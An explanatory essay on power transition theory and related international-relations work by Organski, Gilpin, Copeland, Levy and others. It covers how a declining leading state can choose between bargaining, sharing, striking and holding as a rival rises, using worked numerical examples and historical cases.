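# Power transition theory and the declining leader's choice between sharing and confrontation

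## What is a declining leader, and what choices does it have?

Power transition theory is a body of work in international relations about what happens when one state overtakes another as the strongest in the world. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed it in the late 1950s. The standard view at the time, known as balance of power theory, was that rough equality among great powers keeps the peace, but Organski thought such equality was dangerous. Robert Gilpin and Dale Copeland later developed rival accounts of these transitions. Most of this literature is about why great wars begin, but it also bears on the more practical question of what a leading state can do when its government expects it to fall behind.

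### Falling behind while growing

A declining leader need not be getting weaker. Suppose a single number measures the power of each of two countries, A and B. A starts at 100 and grows by 2 per cent a year. B starts at 60 and grows by 6 per cent.

| Year | A | B | B as a percentage of A | A's share of the combined total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 60% | 63% |
| 8 | 117 | 96 | 82% | 55% |
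| 14 | 132 | 136 | 103% | 49% |
| 18 | 143 | 171 | 120% | 45% |

State A grows every year and ends up 43 per cent stronger than it began, but it falls from a comfortable lead to a clear second place. This is relative decline: a fall in a state's power compared with a rival's, even as its own power grows in absolute terms. The political scientist Jack Levy built his account of war and decline on this idea. His *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) points out that a state whose capabilities are increasing may still have an incentive to act against a rival that is growing faster.

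Relative decline is a fall in the ratio of A to B, and that ratio can fall while the gap between them widens. If B had started at 10, A would have gained 2 points in the first year and B only 0.6, so the gap would have widened even though A was already in relative decline.

Real governments have no such table, partly because there is no agreed way to measure power. Organski's followers multiply a country's GDP by its political capacity, the government's ability to extract resources from society, while Copeland treats military, economic and potential power separately. Leaders also act on forecasts, which is why Levy ties the motive for war to what they perceive. The forecasts can be so wrong that both sides believe they are declining. Levy's possible example is the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Before it, France feared a rising Prussia, and Prussia worried about French army reforms.

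### Leader, challenger and the order between them

A is the dominant state in this pair, meaning that it is the strongest state in an international order and does the most to set the order's rules. Gilpin calls such a state a hegemon. Organski's school avoids that word because even the strongest state cannot control what all the others do, but both terms refer to the same country.

B is the rising challenger, a state whose power is growing fast enough to match or overtake the dominant one. According to Levy's chapter in *China's Ascent* (2008), power transition theorists call a great power a challenger only once it has at least 80 per cent of the dominant state's power. That is also the lower limit of parity, or rough equality, which by convention runs from 80 to 120 per cent. On the numbers above, B enters this range in year 8 and leaves it just after year 18.

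B's satisfaction, the degree to which it accepts the existing international order and its place in it, also matters. The dominant state is satisfied by definition because it shaped the order to suit itself. A dissatisfied state thinks the order distributes benefits unfairly and no longer matches the power it has acquired. Power transition theorists use this distinction to explain why Britain let the United States overtake it peacefully around the end of the nineteenth century but fought Germany soon afterwards. In Levy's summary, the United States shared Britain's institutions and its view of a good international order, so British leaders could guess what an American-led world would look like and accept it, whereas Germany wanted a different order.

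### Preventive and preemptive war

A's government may fear decline even if its people are growing richer every year. Levy's *Preventive War* (2011) lists the reasons: the state's bargaining leverage shrinks, its rival's demands escalate, and war may come anyway, later and on worse terms. *Preventive War*, on the teaching site Game Theory 101, explains the dilemma. Once power has shifted, the two sides will reach a settlement, because war is destructive. But the settlement may be so poor for the declining state that it prefers a destructive war today, while its odds are good.

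A preventive war is one that the attacker begins because it expects to be weaker later. A preemptive war is one that the attacker begins because it believes the enemy is about to attack. Levy illustrates the difference with two Israeli attacks. The 1981 bombing of Iraq's nuclear reactor was preventive, because no Iraqi attack was imminent and Israel aimed to stop Iraq from acquiring a capability that would have permanently changed the balance of power. The 1967 strike on Egypt's airfields was preemptive, because Israel expected an attack and wanted the advantage of moving first. The distinction does not depend on scale, so even a single air raid can be preventive or preemptive.

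A preemptor may want peace but feel cornered, so credible reassurance could still stop it. A preventer wants the war, in the sense that it would demand enormous concessions to call it off and offer few of its own. Reassurance about its rival's current intentions does little because it worries about the balance of power ten years from now.

The two are hard to tell apart from outside, because a state that wants a preventive war may prefer that its enemy fire the first shot. On Levy's reading, German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to check Russia's growth but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, partly to keep the Social Democrats' support for the war. Levy concludes that historians have to look at what decision-makers wanted, because the behaviour can be identical. He also prefers to speak of a preventive motivation, as one cause among several, and knows of no war for which that motivation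 alone was sufficient.

### What makes the preventive motive strong

Levy's 1987 article makes the strength of the motive depend on four expectations:

- how fast the state is losing ground militarily;
- how far behind it will end up;
- how probable a future war with the rival is;
- how probable victory is if the state fights now, at a cost it can accept.

A simple calculation shows how they interact. A's position is worth 1 to A if it keeps it and 0 if it loses it. If A strikes now, it has a 70 per cent chance of keeping its position and loses 0.2 to the fighting whoever wins, so striking is worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If A waits, it keeps its position unless war comes later, which happens with probability q. By then its chance of winning has dropped to 40 per cent, and the fighting again takes away 0.2. Waiting is therefore worth (1 − q) + q × (0.4 − 0.2), or 1 − 0.8q, and striking is better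 only if A's leaders put q above 0.625. If B's eventual advantage is greater and A's later chance of winning is only 20 per cent, the threshold falls to 0.5. If the original numbers hold but A's chance of winning today is 50 per cent, the threshold rises to 0.875.

This crude calculation makes waiting look better than it is, because it assumes that A keeps everything if no war comes, though a stronger B might take a good deal by threat alone. But it shows why fatalism is so dangerous. If q is 1, A bears the cost of war whatever it does, so the cost drops out of the comparison and any worsening of the odds becomes a reason to fight at once. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, said in 1912 that he believed war to be unavoidable and "the sooner the better". Otto von Bismarck, who as chancellor had several times blocked his generals' demands for preventive war, compared such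 a war to suicide for fear of death.

The speed of decline does not appear in the toy model, but Levy's 2011 essay gives two reasons why it might matter. Leaders who cannot tell how far a rival will rise may treat the pace as a clue. A fast shift also leaves less time to rearm, find allies or come to terms, and so removes these alternatives to force.

A state can also decline in a single step. Iraq was not close to overtaking Israel in 1981, but an Iraqi nuclear weapon would have cancelled much of Israel's advantage. Levy thinks limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke force when they carry the rival across a threshold of this kind. But a state with an enormous advantage over a weak but growing opponent has less reason to act preventively, because it faces no immediate threat.

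The choice also depends on the temperament of the people deciding. Levy draws on psychology experiments showing that people facing a sure loss tend to gamble to avoid it, and a declining government sees itself facing a loss. The type of government may matter too. Schweller argues in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that declining authoritarian leaders have historically preferred preventive war and that no democracy has ever begun one. Levy considers the claim about democracies too strong, though he finds it plausible that they are more constrained. States in decline often do not attack. The United States, for example, did not use force to stop the Soviet Union or China from building nuclear weapons.

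### Four courses open to the leader

Suppose that in year 0, A controls a strait and collects all the tolls, and B, whose trade passes through it, wants a say. A has four broad options.

Bargaining means settling disputes on terms that reflect present and expected power. A might give B a third of the tolls now and agree to a schedule that raises B's share to half by year 14. The settlement transfers money and rights but does not change the growth rates that produced the dispute, except to the extent that the tolls help B grow. Its weakness is that B will be strong enough in year 18 to ask for more, and A knows this in year 0.

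Sharing means giving the rival access to capabilities, knowledge or joint control that the leader could have withheld. For example, A hands over the designs of its warships, or puts the strait under a joint patrol with B's officers on the bridge. Unlike a bargain over tolls, this changes the balance of power itself, apparently in B's favor. Levy's 2011 essay lists what a state can do about a loss of relative power other than go to war. Sharing is not on the list, because everything he includes is meant to prevent the loss. The case for sharing has to rest on what A gets in return, which could include inspection rights, a say in how B uses the capability, or a concession in exchange for something B was going to build by itself within a few years.

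Striking means using force before the balance of power shifts. For example, A could bomb B's shipyards in year 3 or fight a full war to break B's navy. Levy notes that if B can rebuild within a few years, the gain from a limited strike may be too short-lived to justify the risk.

The fourth course is to hold, which means keeping the lead for as long as possible and waiting. A keeps the tolls, refuses to sell B marine engines, recruits allies along the coast and spends on its own shipyards. Most of the alternatives to war that Levy lists belong here, including arms building, alliances, other forms of containment, covert action and economic revitalisation. In his 1987 article, he says that alliances are unreliable in the long run and treat the symptoms of a threat, and that industrial revival works too slowly to help a state in immediate danger. But holding makes sense if the leader has reason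 to think the trend will reverse. Levy attributes Britain's appeasement of Germany in the mid-1930s largely to a belief that the German advantage would be temporary.

Most governments combine these courses. In the 1930s, Britain made concessions to Germany to gain time while it built up its own forces, using bargaining to help it hold its position. But a government cannot easily take back a capability it has shared, or return to waiting after it has attacked.

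### Who starts the war, and when

In Organski's power transition theory, a dissatisfied challenger starts the war at about the time it matches the dominant state in power. Gilpin's *The Theory of Hegemonic War* (1988) traces the greatest wars to the uneven growth of power, which sets a hegemon against a rising rival until war decides who will dominate the system. Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues that the dominant state itself is most likely to attack, once its leaders foresee a deep and inevitable decline.

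In the table's example, Organski's followers would watch B and expect trouble from year 8 onwards. Copeland would watch A. If there were several other great powers, he would start worrying well before year 8, because he thinks a declining state in that situation attacks only while it has marked military superiority. Gilpin is harder to place. Copeland groups him with Organski among those who expect the rising state to attack, but in Gilpin's own account of the war between Athens and Sparta, the declining hegemon, Sparta, delivered the ultimatum.

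Copeland objects to the idea of an attacking challenger because a state that is still rising gains by waiting, even if it wants prestige, since victory gets easier every year. In year 8, B would be attacking a country stronger than itself, but by year 18 that country would be weaker than B, and B might get what it wanted without fighting. Levy reached a similar conclusion from the psychology experiments. People who expect a near-certain gain tend to avoid gambles, so the rising state ought to be the cautious one.

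If Organski is right, A has until about year 8 to make the existing order acceptable to B. If Copeland is right, A's own government is the most likely to start a war, and B has reason to be careful long before it catches up.

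## Why does power transition theory expect the challenger to start the war?

Organski's answer starts from a disagreement with balance of power theorists about how countries become strong. When he published his textbook *World Politics* in 1958, they treated each country's resources as more or less fixed, so a state that wanted more power had to gain allies or detach them from its opponent. They also assumed that every state wanted as much power as it could get, and so they saw the stronger side as the danger. States that feared a strong neighbour would band together until neither side could overwhelm the other. If they still fell short, an uncommitted country would join the weaker side, as many historians believe Britain did in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

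Organski later restated the theory with the political scientist Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1981), where they doubt that all states exploit superior strength. They ask why Britain, if all states did so, would have rescued weak coalitions when it could have used one coalition to crush the other and then dominated both. They also point to Sweden, which was once a feared aggressor and became a model of peacefulness, and to the United States, which went in the opposite direction.

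### Power that comes from inside

Their larger objection is that alliances are a minor source of power compared with economic and political development. A large population gives a country great potential for power, but the country realises it only when its economy becomes productive and its government learns to draw on that output. Organski described three stages: potential power, when a country is still poor and agricultural; transitional growth, when it industrialises and its power rises quickly; and power maturity, when growth slows. In 1980 Organski and Kugler placed India and Indonesia in the first stage, China and Brazil in the second, and the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan, Germany and Britain in the third.

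Big countries go through these stages at different times, which is why one overtakes another. A mature, slow-growing leader will lose ground to any larger country that starts to industrialise. Alliances don't prevent this, because the challenger's growth comes from its own factories, schools and tax offices.

Some later versions of the theory also count the support of allies, so a challenger with allies can match the leader's power sooner than it could alone.

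### The grievance of the latecomer

Organski and Kugler picture the world as a pyramid. The dominant state is at the top (the United States in their day, England before it, and "perhaps tomorrow Russia or China"), the great powers come next, and the middle and small powers are below them. Each level is weaker than the one above and gets less from the international order, with less influence over the rules, less favourable trade and less prestige.

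A great power that helped build the international order usually gets a reasonable share of its benefits. Challenges come from states that became powerful later, when the benefits had already gone to others. These latecomers think their new strength entitles them to a better place, but the dominant state and its supporters are rarely willing to give them more than a small part of what they want. A challenger that expects to equal or surpass the dominant state therefore sees little reason to accept second place.

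In power transition theory, a major war requires both dissatisfaction with the international order and parity in power. Many small states are unhappy with the order but could not hope to overturn it. A satisfied great power could perhaps overturn it but has no wish to, and neither does the dominant state. Only the dissatisfied challenger has both the motive and the means, and it gains the means only when its power comes close to the leader's. This is also why Organski thought that preponderance, a large lead for the dominant state and its satisfied supporters, keeps the peace, since the stronger side has no reason to attack and the dissatisfied states would lose.

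*The War Ledger* compares this argument with the balance of power and with collective security, the idea behind the League of Nations that all states should unite against any aggressor.

| | Balance of power | Collective security | Power transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough equality between the two sides | keeps the peace | means war | makes war more likely |
| A lopsided distribution | leads to war | keeps the peace, if the defenders are the stronger side | keeps the peace |
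| Likely aggressor | the stronger side | a state weaker than the coalition against it | a strong but dissatisfied state, weaker than the leader |
| How the distribution of power changes | alliances | alliances | growth at home |

Organski and Kugler wrote that the distribution of power accounts for a critical portion of the causes of war, and that the rest depends on the beliefs, skill and institutions of the people in charge, who may see no threat in a shift in power. Kim and Gates (2015) point out in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China* that Organski predicted China's rise in 1958, when the country was still very poor, but was cautious about whether it would lead to a war with the United States.

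Organski and Kugler argued that nuclear weapons had not made power transition theory obsolete. In their view, nuclear arsenals had not changed the underlying structure of power, and governments in nuclear confrontations did not behave as deterrence theory predicted. If deterrence does work, though, a challenger that reached parity with a nuclear-armed leader would risk annihilation by attacking. Parity would then be much less dangerous than power transition theory implies, and the case for preponderance would be weaker.

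### Measuring who is ahead

Determining when a challenger reaches parity requires a measure of power. National output is a poor predictor of who wins wars, because some governments get far more out of their economies than others. *The War Ledger* therefore added an index of governmental extraction, which compares the revenue a government raises with the revenue expected from an economy of that kind. A government that raises exactly the expected amount scores 1, and one that raises more scores higher.

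Later versions of the theory split output into population and output per person, and multiply their product by political capacity to measure power. Suppose the leader has an economy of 100 and a political capacity of 1, while the challenger has an economy of 80 and a capacity of 1.25. Both have a power of 100, although the challenger's economy is a fifth smaller.

The components of power change at different speeds. A University of Hawaii summary of *Power Transitions* (2000), a book by Ronald Tammen and colleagues that restated the theory for policymakers, describes population as the least volatile component and political capacity as the most volatile. So a leader that watches only its rival's economy could miss a transition. A challenger with an economy of 70 and a capacity of 0.8 has a power of 56, which looks far from parity. If a new government raises the capacity to 1.2, the challenger's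 power rises to 84, inside the zone of parity, without any economic growth.

The formula counts weapons and technology only through the output and revenue behind them, so a country with a strong navy and a small tax base scores as weak. That suits a theory about who can sustain a long war between industrial states. It is less obviously right for a short war, or for a capability that is cheap relative to its effects.

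### When the danger starts and ends

In the earlier example, state A's power starts at 100 and grows by 2 per cent a year, while state B's starts at 60 and grows by 6 per cent. The ratio of B's power to A's therefore grows by a factor of 1.06/1.02, or about 1.039, each year. B's power reaches *r* times A's after ln(*r*/0.6) / ln(1.06/1.02) years, which is about 7.5 years for *r* = 0.8, 13.3 for *r* = 1 and 18 for *r* = 1.2.

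The same formula shows how much depends on B's growth rate:

| B's annual growth | Reaches 80% of A | Overtakes A | Passes 120% of A | Years spent in parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | year 14.8 | year 26.3 | year 35.7 | 20.9 |
| 6% | year 7.5 | year 13.3 | year 18.0 | 10.5 |
| 10% | year 3.8 | year 6.8 | year 9.2 | 5.4 |

A slower challenger gives the dominant state more time to prepare, but the two states then spend longer in the dangerous period near parity. A very fast challenger passes through it in about five years. If danger depended only on the time spent near parity, the dominant state should prefer the fast transition. Organski thought a rapid rise was more dangerous because it gives the dominant state little time to get used to the newcomer and the newcomer's government little time to learn how to use its strength.

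He thought speed was one of several conditions that made war more likely. The others were that the challenger was large enough to match the leader eventually, that the leader was inflexible, that the two countries had no tradition of friendship, and that the challenger wanted to replace the existing order with one of its own. The leader can do very little about the challenger's size or speed, but it has some control over its own flexibility and its relations with the challenger.

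Political capacity also affects these dates. If B's government became 20 per cent more effective in year 0, B would start at 72 and every date in the middle row would come about 4.7 years earlier. B would be in the zone of parity before the end of year 3.

### Why the leader gets so little from striking

Power transition theorists see little reason for the dominant state to strike first. Their simplest argument is that it is satisfied, and a great war would endanger the order it benefits from.

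*The War Ledger* also gives a stronger reason, which Organski and Kugler call the phoenix factor. They found that after major wars the losers recovered in less than two decades, and all the combatants ended up as powerful as they would have been if they had never fought. This makes sense if power comes from development, because bombs destroy factories but the population, most of its skills and its ability to organise survive.

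Suppose A attacks B in year 5, wins, and suffers no lasting damage. Without the war, B would have overtaken A in year 13.3. If B is back on its old path by year 25, it will then be 57 per cent stronger than A. So a complete victory delays the transition by less than twelve years, and A then faces a larger country with good reason to hate it.

This argument has two problems. It concerns whole economies, so it doesn't rule out a strike on a single capability, such as the Israeli raid on Iraq's reactor. Also, a country can recover its output without becoming a challenger again. West Germany and Japan became rich again after 1945, but inside an American-led order that suited them, and they never tried to overthrow it. One could read this as a case for preventive war followed by generous terms. Power transition theorists would reply that the generous terms produced this result, and that offering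 them beforehand would have been far less destructive.

The dominant state's satisfaction is a weaker reason than it seems for expecting the challenger to start the war. A is satisfied with the order because A runs it. If A's leaders expect B to run it in year 18, their satisfaction gives them a motive to prevent that. Levy's preventive motivation and Copeland's theory both rest on this point, which Organski's definition of satisfaction doesn't address.

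### Raising the challenger's satisfaction

If A can't stop B from growing and gains little by fighting, it can only try to change how B feels about the order. Under the theory, A should therefore use the years before parity to give B a stake in that order. In the strait example, A would raise B's share of the tolls, consult it over the rules for shipping, and settle any territorial quarrels while A is still strong enough to get decent terms.

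The theory explains why A should start sharing benefits early, but also why A probably won't share enough. Suppose the international order produces a fixed stream of benefits and B receives a quarter of them in year 0, when it has 37.5 per cent of the two countries' combined power. If nothing changes, B will have half the power in year 13 and still only a quarter of the benefits. To keep B's benefits in line with its power, A would have to double B's share in thirteen years. Organski and Kugler, as noted above, thought dominant states are usually willing to give up only a small part of what they have.

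A hands over no capabilities in any of this, so none of it is sharing. Since B is going to become powerful anyway, the theory gives A no reason to speed up its rise. But it also gives A little reason to fear modest transfers of capability if they make B satisfied, because Organski's followers see a strong, satisfied state as a supporter. According to the University of Hawaii summary, alliances are most stable when their members are satisfied with the system, so a satisfied challenger could even become a dependable ally.

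A would struggle to know whether its concessions had worked, because satisfaction is a state of mind. Researchers look for outward signs of it, such as how closely a country's alliances resemble the leader's or whether it is building up its arms unusually fast. Neither sign is reliable. A country may arm because it is afraid, or avoid alliances with the leader because of a local dispute. The reasoning also risks being circular if historians call Germany dissatisfied mainly because it went to war. The worst possibility for A is a challenger that behaves like a satisfied power until year 18 and then presents its demands.

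### More than one pyramid

The original theory covered only the contest for first place in the world, so it applied to very few wars and did not cover, for instance, two South American rivals. In work published in the 1990s and in the book *Regions of War and Peace* (2002), Douglas Lemke proposed that the global pyramid contains smaller regional ones, each with its own dominant state, local order and challengers. Within a region, too, war is more likely when a dissatisfied state reaches parity with the local leader, as long as the global powers don't step in.

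Lemke placed countries in the same pyramid if they could plausibly send armies against one another, given the distance and terrain between them. Two countries that share a border may hardly be rivals if an impassable mountain range separates them.

Decline is more common in Lemke's version of the theory than in Organski's. A country far weaker than the world's leading powers may still lead its region, see a neighbour catching up, and have to decide what to offer it. It can also be a satisfied supporter of the global leader while fighting to keep or change the local order.

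### Before or after the overtaking?

In 1958 Organski expected the challenger to attack before it had caught up with the leader. But *The War Ledger* tested this and found that the great wars came after the challenger had overtaken the leader. Later power transition researchers have not agreed on the timing.

A is in danger from roughly year 7.5 to 13.3 if war comes before the overtaking, when A is still stronger, and from roughly year 13.3 to 18 if it comes afterwards, when A is weaker. An attack before the overtaking fits the theory's claim that the weaker side is the aggressor, but it is hard to see why B wouldn't wait a few years. An attack afterwards is easier to understand, but then the aggressor is no longer the weaker side.

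Copeland objects that a rising state gains by waiting, and his objection is especially strong against Organski and Kugler's account of the challengers' motives. They say that these states have grown fast and expect to keep growing, which explains their confidence but also gives them a strong reason to wait.

A defender could answer that B loses by waiting, because it gets less than it thinks it deserves in every year that the old order survives. Suppose the order's benefits total 1 a year and B receives 0.25. If B fights, the winner takes all the benefits permanently, and B's chance of winning equals its share of combined power. B also values next year's benefits 5 per cent less than this year's. Ignoring losses from the war, fighting in year 13 is worth about 10.4 to B and waiting until year 18 is worth about 10.1, although B's chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 per cent. An impatient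 challenger might therefore attack at parity. But if B discounts the future at only 2 per cent a year, fighting in year 13 is worth 25.4 and waiting is worth 26.4. Even at 5 per cent, waiting is better if B's losses from the war exceed about a year and a half of the order's entire benefits, and losses in the world wars were far greater than that.

The challenger might also attack early because it expects its growth to slow. Organski's three stages make this plausible, since growth slows as a country matures. But a challenger that attacks because its prospects are worsening closely resembles Copeland's declining state, so this explanation would make power transition theory rely on the mechanism of a rival theory.

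DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, judged the theory by the standards of the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Lakatos held that scientists protect the core assumptions of a research programme by adding and revising secondary hypotheses. These revisions are progressive if they lead to new, testable predictions, and degenerating if they only explain away awkward results. DiCicco and Levy counted Lemke's multiple hierarchies as progress because they extend the theory to new cases. They saw signs of degeneration in how the programme had dealt with when wars happen, who starts them, and the causal mechanism behind them.

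They still called the programme generally progressive, but said that its future depended on explaining these anomalies in a way that was consistent with its core and produced new testable claims. Defenders can fairly point out that the core claim is about the conditions for war, so the theory can be right that parity and dissatisfaction are dangerous without predicting the year in which fighting will start. But this doesn't explain why the challenger would be the one to start it. If nobody can say why a growing challenger would fight before its odds of winning have peaked, a frightened leader might just as well have started the wars that break out near parity, and A's government can't assume that satisfying B is enough to keep the peace.

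## What does Gilpin say a hegemon can do about its decline?

Organski's followers see keeping the challenger content as the leader's main task. Gilpin (1981), in *War and Change in World Politics*, asks instead whether the leader still has the resources to keep its position. He borrows his method from economics and assumes that states behave as if they compared the costs and benefits of changing the international system. He does not think that statesmen actually calculate this way, and he presents his theory as a plausible account of history, not as a set of tested hypotheses.

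### Why dominance stops paying

A dominant state pays for armed forces, allies and foreign aid, and in return gets revenue and a set of rules that suit it. Gilpin argues that such a state expands until further expansion would cost more than it is worth.

Suppose state A can take control of three straits. The first would earn 10 a year in tolls and cost 3 to guard, the second would earn 6 and cost 4, and the third would earn 4 and cost 5. A takes the first two, makes a yearly profit of 9, and stops. If no other powerful state expects to gain from a challenge either, the system is in what Gilpin calls equilibrium.

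Gilpin's central claim is that once a state is dominant, the cost of keeping its position tends to rise faster than its means to pay for it. At home, growth slows as the gains from earlier innovations diminish, and the most effective weapons become more expensive. Private and public consumption grow faster than output, and workers move into services, where productivity rises more slowly. After generations of dominance, people also come to see their privileges as natural, so they neither meet a challenger's reasonable demands nor make the sacrifices needed to resist it. Abroad, rivals grow stronger, and allies pay less than their share because they know that the leader will defend the order in its own interest.

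A country divides its income between protection, consumption and investment. If protection takes 10 per cent of A's income, and its cost grows by 4 per cent a year while income grows by 2 per cent, protection will take 20 per cent after about 36 years. If consumption stays at 70 per cent, investment will have dropped from 20 per cent to 10. This slows A's growth, so protection's share rises even faster. Gilpin's example is the Dutch Republic, which led Europe in finance and industry in the mid-seventeenth century. Land taxes for fleets and armies pushed up the price of food, workers demanded higher wages, and Dutch goods became less competitive in world markets.

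The evidence for ever-rising military costs is mixed. Gilpin noted that defence seemed to take a smaller share of national income in the modern world than it once had. He also knew of states that had renewed themselves, such as imperial China, which kept innovating for centuries. His "laws" are tendencies that a government can sometimes resist.

### Why the lead leaks away

The leader also loses the advantage that made it dominant, because its military and economic techniques spread to its rivals. Gilpin thought that technology was expensive to create but usually easy to spread, and that governments could slow its spread but not prevent it. He applied this to weapons such as Greek fire, the Byzantine Empire's secret incendiary, and to civilian inventions such as the spinning jenny and the electronic computer. Techniques spread faster in an open world economy, through trade and foreign investment.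 He thought the rapid spread of American technology partly explained why American dominance was under strain after a few decades, whereas Britain's had lasted about a century.

The follower can use a technique better than its inventor. It adopts the latest version without repeating the failed experiments, its labour is cheaper, and it has no older equipment or vested interests to protect. But some societies cannot or will not learn from others. Medieval Muslim empires made little use of artillery, and several governments kept advanced weapons out because they feared arming the lower classes. In the modern world, a country also needs an industrial and scientific base before it can use advanced military techniques.

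If B will master A's ship designs in ten years whatever A does, then A loses five years of advantage, rather than a permanent lead, by handing them over in year 5. Sharing could therefore make sense for A if its government has a good idea of how long it could keep the designs to itself, and if B offers something worth five years of superiority. Gilpin didn't draw this conclusion.

### The menu

By now, B is much stronger, but the borders, the trading rules and the ranking of states still reflect the old balance of power. Gilpin calls this disequilibrium. B has more to gain from changing the system, and A finds it harder to pay for defending it. A can raise more resources or reduce its costs, and Gilpin describes several policies for reducing costs. The last column of this table matches them to a declining leader's four options: bargain, share, strike and hold.

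| Policy | One of Gilpin's examples | Main danger | Closest course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise more resources | Venice moving money between defence and investment | Taxpayers and subject allies revolt | Hold |
| Destroy or weaken the challenger | Sparta against Athens | The war escapes control | Strike |
| Expand to a safer perimeter | Rome's later conquests | Overextension | Strike, often at a third party, in order to hold |
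| Abandon commitments | The Byzantine Empire leaving its western provinces | The leader looks weak | Hold, on a smaller scale |
| Seek allies or rapprochement | Britain's 1902 alliance with Japan | The leader overpays, or the ally turns on it | Bargain with a third state |
| Make concessions to the challenger | Britain giving way to the United States | The challenger demands more | Bargain |

Gilpin prefers that the leader raise more resources, especially by becoming more efficient. Higher taxes work for a while, but the French monarchy's attempt to raise money to compete with Britain helped set off the revolution of 1789. Governments therefore turn to inflation or try to manipulate the terms of trade, which also causes hardship. Innovation avoids these problems, but it means reforming institutions whose beneficiaries will resist, and those beneficiaries tend to be most entrenched in an ageing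 society.

Gilpin calls destroying the challenger the "first and most attractive response" among the ways of cutting costs. It removes the cause of the rising costs, and the leader can do it while it still has the military advantage. Suppose B's new navy doubles the cost of guarding A's two straits, from 3 and 4 to 6 and 8. A's profit falls from 9 to 2. If A gives up the second strait, which now loses money, its profit recovers only to 4. If A destroys B's navy, its profit returns to 9.

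Gilpin thinks statesmen who believed they had to choose between fighting and declining have "most generally fought". But in this example, victory is worth only 5 a year more than retreat. If B rebuilds its navy in 15 years, A gains from the war only when its losses are below 75, assuming it is certain to win. Gilpin's main warning is that leaders who start a preventive war soon lose control of it, so they cannot know their losses in advance.

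A hegemon can reduce its costs by expanding to a frontier that is easier to defend. But a state used to expanding finds it hard to stop, and every new frontier has its own troublesome neighbours.

Alliances let the leader share the costs of the order in exchange for giving its allies some of the benefits. Gilpin lists several problems with this. A great power tends to overpay, as he thought the United States had done in NATO. A smaller ally can drag it into its own quarrels, and the more members an alliance has, the less each gains from staying loyal. An ally that grows strong may also change sides. The Romans brought the Goths into the empire to help defend its frontiers and taught them Roman military techniques, which the Goths then used against Rome.

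None of the policies Gilpin describes involves sharing with the main challenger. The closest he comes is the story of the Goths, which he tells as a warning.

### Why concessions are risky

Gilpin regretted that the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia, had so discredited appeasement. He thought it had sometimes worked, but called it the most difficult form of retrenchment.

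Any retreat is risky because it reveals weakness. Allies look for the best deal they can get from the rising power, and rivals try to take advantage. In the example, giving up the second strait leaves A worse off if it encourages B to press so hard on the first that the cost of guarding it rises from 6 to more than 8. Waiting is dangerous too, because a state that retreats only after a threat or a defeat loses even more prestige.

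Concessions are also hard to time, because they work best when the leader feels least need to make them. Gilpin took this argument from the British historian E. H. Carr, who believed that Germany had legitimate grievances after the First World War. Britain and France had no incentive to meet Germany's demands while it was disarmed. Once it had rearmed, concessions that might have satisfied it a few years earlier looked like weakness and encouraged it to ask for more.

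Britain's behaviour before 1914 is Gilpin's best example of successful retrenchment. It settled a border dispute in Venezuela on American terms in the 1890s and accepted American primacy in the Caribbean. It allied with Japan in 1902, and settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. Britain made room for these lesser rivals so that it could concentrate on the navy of the most dangerous one, Germany. But it never reached an agreement with Germany, because neither government would trust the other with its security.

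Gilpin concludes that peaceful change is easiest within an international system and hardest when control of the system itself is at issue. He knew of no dominant state that had willingly given up its dominance to avoid a war. Parham (2023), in *To Escape the Thucydides Trap, Washington Must Prioritize*, instead distinguishes major interests, which a declining state can give up, from vital ones, for which it will fight. He argues that the United States and Japan affected only Britain's major interests in the 1890s, whereas Germany threatened a vital one, the European balance of power, in 1939. The distinction fits both cases but is hard to apply in advance. Parham counts Czechoslovakia as a major interest and Poland as a vital one, but a British minister at the time could easily have classified them differently.

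### When adjustment fails

If the leader can neither raise its resources nor cut its commitments enough, Gilpin expects a hegemonic war, a war that decides which state or states will govern the system. The dominant state and its challenger fight each other directly over the nature of the international order, with few limits on the means they use, and most other states join in. Gilpin's examples include the Peloponnesian War, Rome's second war with Carthage, the Thirty Years' War, the wars of Louis XIV and Napoleon, and the two world wars.

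Gilpin says three conditions usually precede hegemonic war. States run out of room to expand, so one state's gain becomes another's loss. At least one great power comes to fear that its position will worsen with time. Leaders begin to lose control of events. Gilpin calls the war that a fearful power might start "preemptive", but in Levy's terms it is preventive, which puts Gilpin closer to Copeland than to Organski.

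The winner of a war may not benefit from its victory. Gilpin points out that the main combatants often exhaust each other, allowing a state on the edge of the system to rise. Britain helped defeat Germany twice, but the United States became the dominant power.

Gilpin accepted that nuclear weapons deterred all-out war, but he did not believe they had ended the problem. He thought a rising state might use a series of limited wars to change the system, with the dominant state too afraid of escalation to stop it. He also suspected that diplomats would compromise less because they no longer expected a deadlock to lead to war.

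Gilpin's argument is difficult to test because it allows disequilibrium to end in either adjustment or war. But researchers can check one of his claims, that declining powers seldom retrench.

### How often do declining powers retrench?

MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline?*, found the opposite. They define retrenchment as an intentional reduction in the overall cost of a state's foreign policy. *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, their Belfer Center policy brief, defines a great power as being in acute relative decline if it lost its place in the ranking of great powers by GDP for at least five years. They found 18 such cases since 1870 and judged that the declining power had retrenched in 11 to 15 of them (61 to 83 per cent).

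These states typically shifted burdens to allies, cut military spending and personnel, and avoided disputes. The speed of their decline explained how far they retrenched and in what form. Democratic politics, bureaucracies and interest groups mattered less than earlier writers had thought.

MacDonald and Parent also found that great powers in acute decline were less likely than others to start or escalate militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars. Declining powers tended to offer concessions where they had less at stake. This is evidence against the idea that decline usually makes a state aggressive, but many of the disputes were minor, and states that start few disputes may still occasionally start a catastrophic war.

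Their book *Twilight of the Titans* (2018) reduced the number of cases to 16. The declining power stuck to the status quo in only two of them, according to The Federalist's *The Case for Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment Post Trump* (2019). Only states that retrenched ever recovered their former position, according to the synopsis on the bookseller Powell's website.

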